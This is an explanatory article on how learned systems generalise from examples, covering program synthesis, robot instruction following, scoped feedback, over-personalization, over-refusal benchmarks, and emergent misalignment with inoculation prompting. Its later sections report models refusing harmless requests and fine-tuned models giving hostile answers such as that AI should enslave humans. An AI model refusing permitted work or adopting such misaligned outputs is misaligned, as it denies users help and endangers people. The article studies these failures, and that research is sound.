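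*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2020) describes a synthesizer for languages of this kind. A neural network reads the demonstrations and proposes a complete grammar, an ordered list of rules such as "*x* kiki *y* becomes *y* *x*". The synthesizer runs each proposed grammar on every demonstration and stops at the first one that reproduces them all. The order of the rules helps decide which function word applies first, so a grammar with the wrong reading of "kiki" fails the check if a demonstration's output depends on that reading.

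On the task that Lake and colleagues gave people, the synthesizer scored 98.75%. When it built a grammar from the network's most likely choice at each step instead of searching, it scored 37.5%. A network that predicted the circles without a grammar scored 25%. The synthesizer had trained on random grammars of the same general form, so its hypothesis space suited the task unusually well.

A grammar that passes the check can still be wrong. Nye and colleagues found that with too few demonstrations, several grammars often fitted all of them but gave wrong answers on new commands. With 50 or more demonstrations, the probability of any error on the new commands fell below 1%.

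### Learning to recognise success

Most instructions allow many correct results. "Build an L-like shape from red blocks" does not specify where the shape should be or which way it should face. A picture of one finished shape does not exclude other arrangements, so the learner has the same problem that Popper had with sorted lists.

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, introduced AGILE, a method for training an agent that moves blocks around a grid. The demonstrations pair an instruction with a finished arrangement, called a goal state, and leave out the steps that led to it. AGILE trains two neural networks together. The reward model estimates D(c, s), the probability that state s satisfies instruction c. The policy controls the agent, which earns a reward whenever D(c, s) is above 0.5. The reward model learns by minimising

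E_visited[−log(1 − D(c, s))] + E_goals[−log D(c, s)].

The first term averages over states the agent has recently visited and pushes D towards 0 for them. The second averages over the goal states in the demonstrations and pushes D towards 1 for them.

The agent therefore supplies the negative examples. If the reward model is too broad, the agent earns rewards for reaching states that the model wrongly accepts, and those states then enter the training data as negatives. This resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, because the search for errors concentrates on cases that the current rule accepts.

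However, AGILE has no verifier to check the labels. It labels every state the agent visits as a failure, even when the agent has done what the instruction required. As the agent improves, more of these labels are wrong, which makes the reward model worse and, in turn, the agent.

To address this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the visited states by D and discard the highest-ranked ones, since these are the most likely to be real successes. The best setting kept only the lowest 25% as negatives, and the agent then succeeded in 99.5% of episodes on a task about spatial relations. An agent with access to the true reward and an additional training objective reached 99.9%. When AGILE kept more of the visited states, the agent learned faster at first but started to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. But discarding too many states is likely to remove near misses as well, because they look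 very much like successes. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that this can deprive the reward model of its most informative negatives.

One instruction in this task was to put a red circle "north from" a blue square. Bahdanau and colleagues required the circle to be immediately above the square, a choice they described as arbitrary. AGILE had to infer this rule from goal states that all fit "anywhere above" too. If the agent leaves the circle two cells above the square, that state can become a negative example, and no goal state ever contradicts the label, so the method favours the narrower reading. A user who meant "anywhere above" but showed only adjacent blocks would probably get the wrong rule.

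AGILE also needed a lot of data. The agent succeeded 60% of the time with 8,000 demonstrations, and the best results took more than 100,000. In a second task, the agent had to build shapes from blocks, and the researchers judged 200 results by eye instead of programming a test for success. The agent built the right shape in 92% of episodes with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, where blocks of the other colour got in its way.

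### Instructions with exceptions

A vision-language-action model learns to turn camera images and a written instruction in ordinary language into a robot's movements. Most of its training demonstrations are paired with affirmative instructions, such as "pick up the hamburger".

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested three such models on negated instructions, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". The models were Nvidia's GR00T, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. In ten simulated scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the task and respected every exception. The table gives success rates on negated instructions after three kinds of training:

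| Model | Affirmative demonstrations only | Affirmative and negated demonstrations | Affirmative demonstrations, then NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 1.05% | 68.85% | 57.75% |
| π0 | 15.40% | 71.25% | 63.30% |
| π0.5 | 2.60% | 88.60% | 88.45% |

After the same training, the models succeeded on 71.09%, 68.20% and 92.77% of affirmative instructions, so poor motor skills can't explain the first column. π0.5 also did far worse on negated instructions than if it had chosen at random between the permitted and forbidden options, which suggests that it systematically chose whatever the instruction named. The rule "act on what the instruction names" is consistent with affirmative demonstrations, because their instructions never mention something to avoid.

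The demonstrations with negated instructions that corrected this were also positive examples. One paired "pick up one fruit but not the apple" with a robot picking up an orange. A robot following the wrong rule would pick up the apple, but the correction didn't require a demonstration of that labelled as a mistake.

Collecting demonstrations of negated instructions is expensive, so Li and colleagues devised NegaAlign, which derives its training signal from existing demonstrations of affirmative instructions. They paired each negated instruction with at least one affirmative instruction that satisfies it and one that it excludes. For example, "pick up the drink that is not red" is satisfied by "pick up the drink that is green" and excludes "pick up the drink that is red".

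NegaAlign then runs the original model twice on images from a recorded demonstration with the green drink, once with each affirmative instruction. It compares the model's internal representations from the two runs to find the parts of the image on which the choice depends. It then adds small new layers to the model and trains them so that, in those parts, the negated instruction produces nearly the same representation as "pick up the drink that is green". The rest of the model stays fixed, and this stage does not use the recorded movements.

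Li and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm with five household tasks. NegaAlign raised success on negated instructions from 31 of 250 trials to 222, while success on affirmative ones barely changed, from 229 to 227. The robot still handed over a knife in 21 of 25 trials when instructed to, so it had not simply learned to avoid knives. The new layers include a gate that is meant to leave affirmative instructions alone. Without the gate, the correction affected those instructions too, and success on them in simulation fell from 92.51% to 40.52%.

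These results don't show that the models learned what "not" means in general. Li and colleagues tested them on the same negated instructions they had matched by hand with affirmative ones, so a person had already worked out, for example, that "not red" meant "green" in a particular scene. They also had a small vision-language model rewrite each instruction as an affirmative one before π0.5 carried it out, and success on negated instructions was 55.70%. Some of the rewritten instructions were too broad, such as "place any food on the plate" where the original had excluded the chips.

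### Instructions that trigger familiar movements

Models can also fail when an instruction contains no exception. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a version of π0.5 that had learned to put a bowl on a cabinet. When they asked it to put a plate there instead, it could still smoothly move the bowl onto the cabinet.

They compare two idealised policies, where ℓ is the instruction, s the scene and a the action:

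- grounded: π(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))
- instruction-keyed: π(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

The grounded policy maps the instruction to what it refers to, r(ℓ), finds that in the scene with g, and acts accordingly. The instruction-keyed policy finds the training instruction most similar to the new one, k(ℓ), and repeats the movement that went with it. If each training instruction always comes with roughly the same movement, both policies fit the demonstrations, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

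Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that makes controlled changes to simulated robot tasks. π0.5's average success rate across the four groups of tasks was 96% on the familiar versions and 96% when only the wording changed. It dropped to 27% when objects swapped places and to 26% when the instruction was for a different task.

In 381 attempts at altered tasks, the robot carried out the original task 52% of the time and another task from its training 15% of the time. It did what the altered task required, or nearly so, in 27% of attempts, and 4% were incoherent. Excluding alterations where the familiar movement could still be correct, 87% of attempts followed familiar behaviour.

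The robot used both its cameras and the instruction, but did not combine them to choose the right target. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues swapped the object named in the instruction with another one, then moved the second object 10 cm from its new position. The robot adjusted its reach to the shifted object every time, although it was the wrong one, so it was responding to what its cameras showed. It also responded to the words, since changing them sometimes made it switch to another task it knew.

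To address this, Chen and colleagues added scenes in which the same instruction requires a different action. In simulation, they mirrored or shifted the objects in a recorded scene, transformed the arm's path to match, replayed it and kept the successful attempts. In a controlled comparison where objects had exchanged places, the method raised the average success rate from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the new scenes, and training on each scene together with its counterpart added a few percentage points.

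A test on a real robot arm shows that variety in demonstrations matters more than quantity. Chen and colleagues trained one model on 400 demonstrations in a single layout and another on 400 spread over four layouts that required different reaches. With objects in positions new to both models, the first succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. The second model's successes rose to 35 when it also trained on matching scenes together.

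The new scenes must give the model visible evidence that the action should change. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Similar images were now paired with different actions, so the model had no good basis for choosing between them. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, avoided the problem.

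The new training also helps only with distinctions that the demonstrations contain. In one group of tasks, when the instruction named a new destination, the original model still put the black bowl in the original place in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 3 of 30 after the new training. But when the instruction named a new object, both models still picked up the bowl. Every training instruction in that group named the same bowl, so a model could complete the training tasks without using the word for the object.

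### Where the comparison with synthesis is loose

A synthesizer such as Popper rejects a rule as soon as one example contradicts it, whereas training a neural network on a contradictory example only makes the old behaviour less likely. After training with the new scenes, π0.5 still followed familiar behaviour in 47% of the 381 altered tasks, down from 69%. The two models also differed in which parts the researchers had fine-tuned, so the scenes may not account for the whole change. A robot policy also doesn't come with a list of the rules it might have learned, which makes it harder to find a question that would distinguish between them.

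A robot can also fail to carry out an instruction whose meaning it has learned correctly. Bahdanau and colleagues tested this by making the red squares in AGILE's grid immovable. The agent's success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%, although almost all of them were still possible and their meaning had not changed. Further practice with the old reward model, which the researchers kept fixed, raised success to 69.3%. A robot's failed attempt is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong rule than a synthesized program's wrong output, unless the robot can do the same task under a different instruction. Li and colleagues' affirmative trials provide that check. Their robot put the stainless-steel bowl in the microwave in all 25 trials when asked to, and the ceramic bowl in 24 of 25. When told to use any bowl except the stainless-steel one, it failed all 50 times.

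## Learning how far an instruction applies

"Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" contains two rules, one about what to do and one about when to do it. A system can learn the first perfectly and still get the second wrong, for instance by dropping emojis from messages to the user's friends. Suppose S is the scope the user intends, x is a request and f(x) is the system's usual answer. The system should then give

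- f(x) without emojis, if x is in S
- f(x) unchanged, if x is outside S.

Emoji-free emails to the boss are positive examples of S, but they fit broader scopes just as well:

emails to the boss → work emails → all emails → everything the system writes

More emails to the boss cannot rule out any of the broader scopes. An email to a friend that keeps its emojis rules out the last two, and one to a colleague that keeps them rules out all three.

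### Turning one sentence into examples

The emoji instruction comes from *RLVF*, by Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), who wanted people to be able to correct a language model with a single sentence of feedback. When they put the sentence in the model's prompt, the model also followed it where it was irrelevant. Their method, C3PO, uses a second language model, GPT-4, to write examples where the feedback applies and examples where it doesn't.

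One piece of feedback was to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. C3PO needs three groups of prompts for it:

| Group | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | GPT-4 |
| Near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | GPT-4 |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | An existing collection of varied prompts |

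The near-scope prompts are near misses. They look as if the feedback might apply, but it doesn't.

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the feedback could be relevant, then writes in-scope and near-scope prompts for each category.
2. The model that received the feedback answers the prompts in all three groups as it normally would.
3. For the in-scope prompts, the same model revises its answers to follow the feedback. Each of these prompts x now has a preferred answer y⁺ (the revision) and a rejected answer y⁻ (the original).
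4. Training makes the revised answers more likely on in-scope prompts and preserves the original answers on the other two groups.

The training objective has one term for each group:

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope)

L_DPO stands for direct preference optimisation. For one in-scope prompt it is

−log σ( log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where π₀ gives the original model's probabilities, π gives the new model's, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The term shrinks as training makes the revision more likely relative to the original answer. L_SFT is −log π(y|x), where y is the original model's answer, so it is small if the new model still tends to give that answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

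Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 100 pieces of feedback, half of which they wrote themselves and half of which came from GPT-4. The in-scope score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback than the original ones did. The other score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the model's behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same. *RLVF* gives these averages:

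| Method | In-scope improvement | Unwanted change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether the feedback applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on revised in-scope answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Preference training on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
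| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO produced 0.11 less in-scope improvement and 0.35 less unwanted change. The abstract describes the drop in unwanted change as "reducing overgeneralization by 30%", which is roughly the absolute difference. Relative to the original 0.503, the reduction is 70%.

Preference training on in-scope prompts only, which is C3PO without its two protective terms, did worse than C3PO on both measures. Including examples where the feedback didn't apply therefore didn't reduce obedience here. But when the researchers added such examples to ordinary training on revised answers, the in-scope score fell from 0.470 to 0.367.

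The user's one sentence of feedback is the only information the user gives about where the instruction applies. GPT-4 determines which prompts are near misses, and it also scored most of the answers, so the results partly measure agreement with GPT-4's interpretation of the feedback. If the user also wanted bare code snippets for C++, C3PO would have trained the model not to give them.

### Stored preferences in newer models

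Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and today's assistants follow instructions much better. Many of them also store the user's preferences and add them to every conversation, often without specifying when each preference applies. The assistant then has to infer that someone who enjoys jokes does not want them in a letter to a court clerk.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested this with ten invented users. Each user's memory held about 152 facts and preferences, five of which were preferences about style, such as using emojis or being called "Rambo". The models wrote formal messages for 39 combinations of recipient and task, such as asking a bank's loan officer for a personal loan. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message, and the researchers kept only clear cases. The table shows how often four of the ten models applied preferences, first with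 an ordinary memory prompt and then with an added instruction to use only those that suited the task:

| Model | Unsuitable, ordinary prompt | Suitable, ordinary prompt | Unsuitable, added instruction | Suitable, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 88.69% | 12.80% | 84.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 87.63% | 40.68% | 84.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 87.93% | 14.04% | 84.75% |
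| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 87.33% | 21.52% | 86.55% |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones, so the context hardly affected which ones it applied. One model described a tenant's rental history from a comedian's perspective, and another laid out a legal dispute as a school newsletter. Every model could recall all the target preferences when asked, so forgetting did not cause these errors. Yoon and colleagues compared versions with and without explicit reasoning in two model families, and in both, reasoning raised the rates at which models applied suitable and unsuitable preferences.

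They conclude that models treat preferences as rules to enforce everywhere, and that prompting doesn't fully solve the problem. The second half of the table supports a more hopeful reading. One extra instruction removed most of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and cost it less than four points on suitable preferences, so the model must have been able to recognise most of the unsuitable cases. (Newer models have since replaced all four. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 88.67% of a sample of 300, so small differences between models mean little.)

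Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*. They asked openly available models to label each preference "apply" or "suppress", and separately to write the message. On the BenchPreS tasks, Google's Gemma-4-31B labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences correctly. But when the same model wrote the messages, a judge scored the leakage of unsuitable preferences at 9.44 out of 10.

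Jang and colleagues then asked for the labels and the message together, with the labels first. Most of the remaining errors were wrong labels that the model then followed. Ministral-3-8B, a small model, had correctly labelled 84% of unsuitable preferences when labelling was the whole task, but only 19% when it also had to write the message afterwards.

To see what had changed, they read off a score for each preference at the moment of decision:

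s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

The model applies a preference if its score, s, is above zero. Jang and colleagues found that a prospective writing task mainly raised the scores of both suitable and unsuitable preferences, rather than blurring the difference between them. For example, if a suitable preference scores 4 and an unsuitable one −2, adding 3 to each gives 7 and 1, so the model applies both although it still ranks them correctly. Subtracting a fixed amount, estimated on separate data, from every score reduced the leakage of unsuitable preferences and left most suitable ones in place.

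A model can overgeneralise a preference even when it has the information it needs to tell where the preference applies. For these models, a higher threshold for applying a preference may help more than further examples of where it applies. Jang and colleagues tested models with up to 31 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may fail for other reasons.

Irrelevant memories can also affect the content of an answer. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "advice inflation", in which a model answers a neutral question with personal advice. One test question is a request for a plain-language explanation of a balance sheet, which is the same whoever asks. *OP-Bench* (2026) traces part of the problem to the memory system, which retrieves memories even when they are unrelated to the question. The models then attend more to those memories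 than to the question.

### Refusing harmless requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but models can also apply this training too broadly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a computer program. A model may refuse this question because it resembles a request for help with violence.

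Refusals of harmful requests don't show which feature of a request matters, and ordinary harmless requests add little. Consider two rules a model might learn:

| Request | Refuse if it contains "kill" | Refuse if answering would help someone do harm |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill my neighbour?" | refuses | refuses |
| "How do I bake bread?" | answers | answers |
| "How to kill a python process" | refuses | answers |
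| "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" | answers | refuses |

Both rules fit a training set that contains only the first two kinds of request. A model that has learned the rule about "kill" wrongly refuses harmless requests that contain the word (the third kind) and complies with harmful ones that don't (the fourth).

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, was an early set of test questions for unnecessary refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes how XSTest and a similar benchmark, OR-Bench, measure these refusals with prompts that use risky-sounding language but are harmless in context. It also cites recent work that traces many of these refusals to overgeneralisation from words or meanings.

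A model that never refuses would get a perfect score on a test with only harmless requests, so XSTest includes 200 unsafe prompts alongside its 250 safe ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts in twelve categories. In some categories, the researchers made unsafe prompts by removing or changing whatever made a safe prompt safe, so the two differ mainly in the feature that should decide the answer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) likewise pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones built around a shared element. It also runs two automatic checks on a model's responses to harmful prompts, one for unsafe content and one for refusals, and uses XSTest's safe prompts to see whether the model has become too cautious.

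The same kind of pair can serve as training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* proposes a contrastive training stage that teaches a model to separate harmful prompts from those that only look harmful. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a contrastive objective. On all five benchmarks tested, applying the method to the whole block of layers involved in safety decisions reduced unnecessary refusals more than applying it to part of that block.

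That comparison covers three versions of one method, all with the same contrastive objective, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the pairs. The C3PO experiments come closer to isolating it because they include the same training with and without out-of-scope examples. Adding those examples halved the unwanted changes, from 0.269 to 0.133, but the model followed the feedback somewhat less well where it did apply. For refusals, the equivalent drawback would be answering harmful requests more often.

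### Training on poems, answering questions

Examples from one narrow task leave the scope of everything in them open. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, started from language models that had only learned to continue text. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, such a model might continue with a request for a cake recipe. The researchers fine-tuned copies on a single task each, then gave them general requests and compared their answers with those of a model trained on about 1,000 varied instructions. A score of 50% would mean equal quality:

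| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained on poetry learned to answer requests of all kinds, mostly in prose, even though their examples also fit the rule "reply to everything in verse". They kept verse mainly for prompts similar to the training prompts, but answered requests of every other kind too. But models trained on maths problems often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, as the maths solutions did.

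Hewitt and colleagues think that answering spread so easily because the original models could nearly do it already. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 ranked the correct response to an instruction above the response to a different one 80.4% of the time. The researchers also got Llama-2 to follow instructions without fine-tuning by combining it with three handwritten rules. The rules made it more likely to stop as the answer grew longer, penalised repeated words and changed the probabilities of 15 words. The combination scored 24.4%, about the same as the best narrow training.

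The models trained on chess were the exception, and replied to almost every prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is because games nearly always open with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn. There is no general way to tell from the examples which of their features a model will carry over to other prompts.

### Training on insecure code

A feature that spreads can also be harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, for instance that artificial intelligence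 should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% with the more capable GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. They therefore suggest that the model generalises from the assistant's apparent intent, which looks malicious when the assistant inserts a flaw without telling the user, but helpful when the user requested it.

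However, the model misbehaved more often when its output had to resemble the training data, as when it had to answer ordinary questions in the format of a Python string. Later experiments replaced the code with bad advice, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of out-of-domain prompts after training on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports respectively.

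### Why the general solution wins

A training set of bad financial advice fits both a narrow rule, "give bad financial advice", and a general one, "give bad advice". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and their co-workers compared the narrow and general solutions on efficiency and stability, and found the general one much easier to reach. A solution is efficient if a small change to the model's weights fits the training data, and stable if the fit survives small disturbances to those weights. This resembles a preference for short rules, because the narrow solution needs an extra condition about finance.

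A toy calculation shows how a preference for small changes could have this effect. Suppose training can increase bad advice through a weight *a* on a feature that is active in every conversation with strength *s*, and a weight *b* on a feature that is active with strength 1 only when the topic is money. Fitting the training data requires a total effect of 1. Every example is about money, so any pair of weights with *sa* + *b* = 1 will do. The pair with the smallest *a*² + *b*² is

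a = s/(s² + 1), b = 1/(s² + 1),

and its effect on conversations about other topics is

sa = s²/(s² + 1).

If the two features are equally strong, half of the bad behaviour spreads to other topics. If the general feature is three times as strong, 90% of it does. The narrow solution, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, fits just as well, but in the second case it is ten times as large a change by this measure. Adding examples of good advice on other topics would require *sa* to be zero, leaving only the narrow solution.

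Real networks have far more than two weights, but some of the evidence fits this picture. Betley and colleagues cite work by OpenAI researchers who found that training on insecure code strengthens an internal "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active in conversations unrelated to code. In the same work, emergent misalignment appeared only if at least 75% of the training examples contained insecure code. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. No schedule made the model behave meaningfully better elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well. They tested only one model and one dataset, so other methods might still succeed.

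*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, arguing that narrow fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. If so, the model forgets its good behaviour, and the examples need not teach a general rule about being bad. A result from Zhang and colleagues seems to fit this explanation. When they trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted ones caused more. But forgetting cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Betley and colleagues also found misaligned answers in a model that had never had safety training. However, that model replied to everything with code, which made its answers hard to classify. A script that displays "join my cult", for example, could count as either insecure code or general misbehaviour.

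Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation based on the prompts. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal responses to training and test prompts in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike for prompts the model had already represented similarly. The model's state before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in how well it behaved on different questions afterwards. So what a model has already learned may help determine how far new training spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this idea by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks. For tasks that were harder to learn, bad behaviour seemed to spread between domains only if the model had seen enough of it in its original training data.

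*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is. Its experiments did produce broad misalignment, and at first a handful of good examples seemed to remove it almost at once. Most of that rapid recovery depended on a difference in length between the good and bad responses. When the lengths were equalised, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This is a reason to be cautious about reports that a little good data cures the problem. It is a weaker objection to the original finding, because Betley and colleagues' controls, in which the prompts asked for insecure code, used the same responses.

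### Changing what the examples imply

The control with requested insecure code suggests a remedy, which is to change the instruction that comes with the bad responses and leave the responses as they are. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train the model with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the prompt when the model is in use.

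In the simplest test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in general conversation. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model replied in English after training but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

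Without the instruction, the examples suggest that the assistant speaks Spanish by default, but with it they suggest only that the assistant speaks Spanish when told to, which the model already did. Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the responses less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In the toy calculation, if the instruction alone produces 80% of the required effect, training has to supply only the other 20%. With a general feature three times as strong, the spread to other topics falls from 90% to 18%.

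The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure-code examples, and the model afterwards gave far fewer misaligned answers to general questions. It still wrote insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general and didn't explain the code. A specific prompt about subtle errors in code was also effective, but a similarly worded placebo that didn't mention errors was not, so the content of the instruction matters.

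One of Tan and colleagues' datasets fits poorly with the idea that models generalise from malicious intent. It contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet it also caused some misalignment, and the prompt about malice reduced that as well. They suggest that the model somehow treats these harmless answers as ill-intentioned.

Wichers and colleagues independently developed the same technique in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They found that prompts work better the more strongly they elicit the bad behaviour before training. Developers can therefore compare many prompts on the untrained model and then train only once. But a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may not follow such prompts. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts meant to elicit bad medical advice or general misalignment often failed. The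 researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt and chose "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor", which worked better. For some other traits, no prompt they used had much effect.

Inoculation also leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still gave rare misaligned answers, and did so more readily under certain system prompts about writing code that were never used in training. Training had narrowed the bad behaviour to situations that resemble the inoculation prompt, and it is hard to predict which situations the model will treat as similar. Small changes in wording also mattered. Prompts that mentioned "malice" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, while those that mentioned only being "evil" were somewhat less effective.
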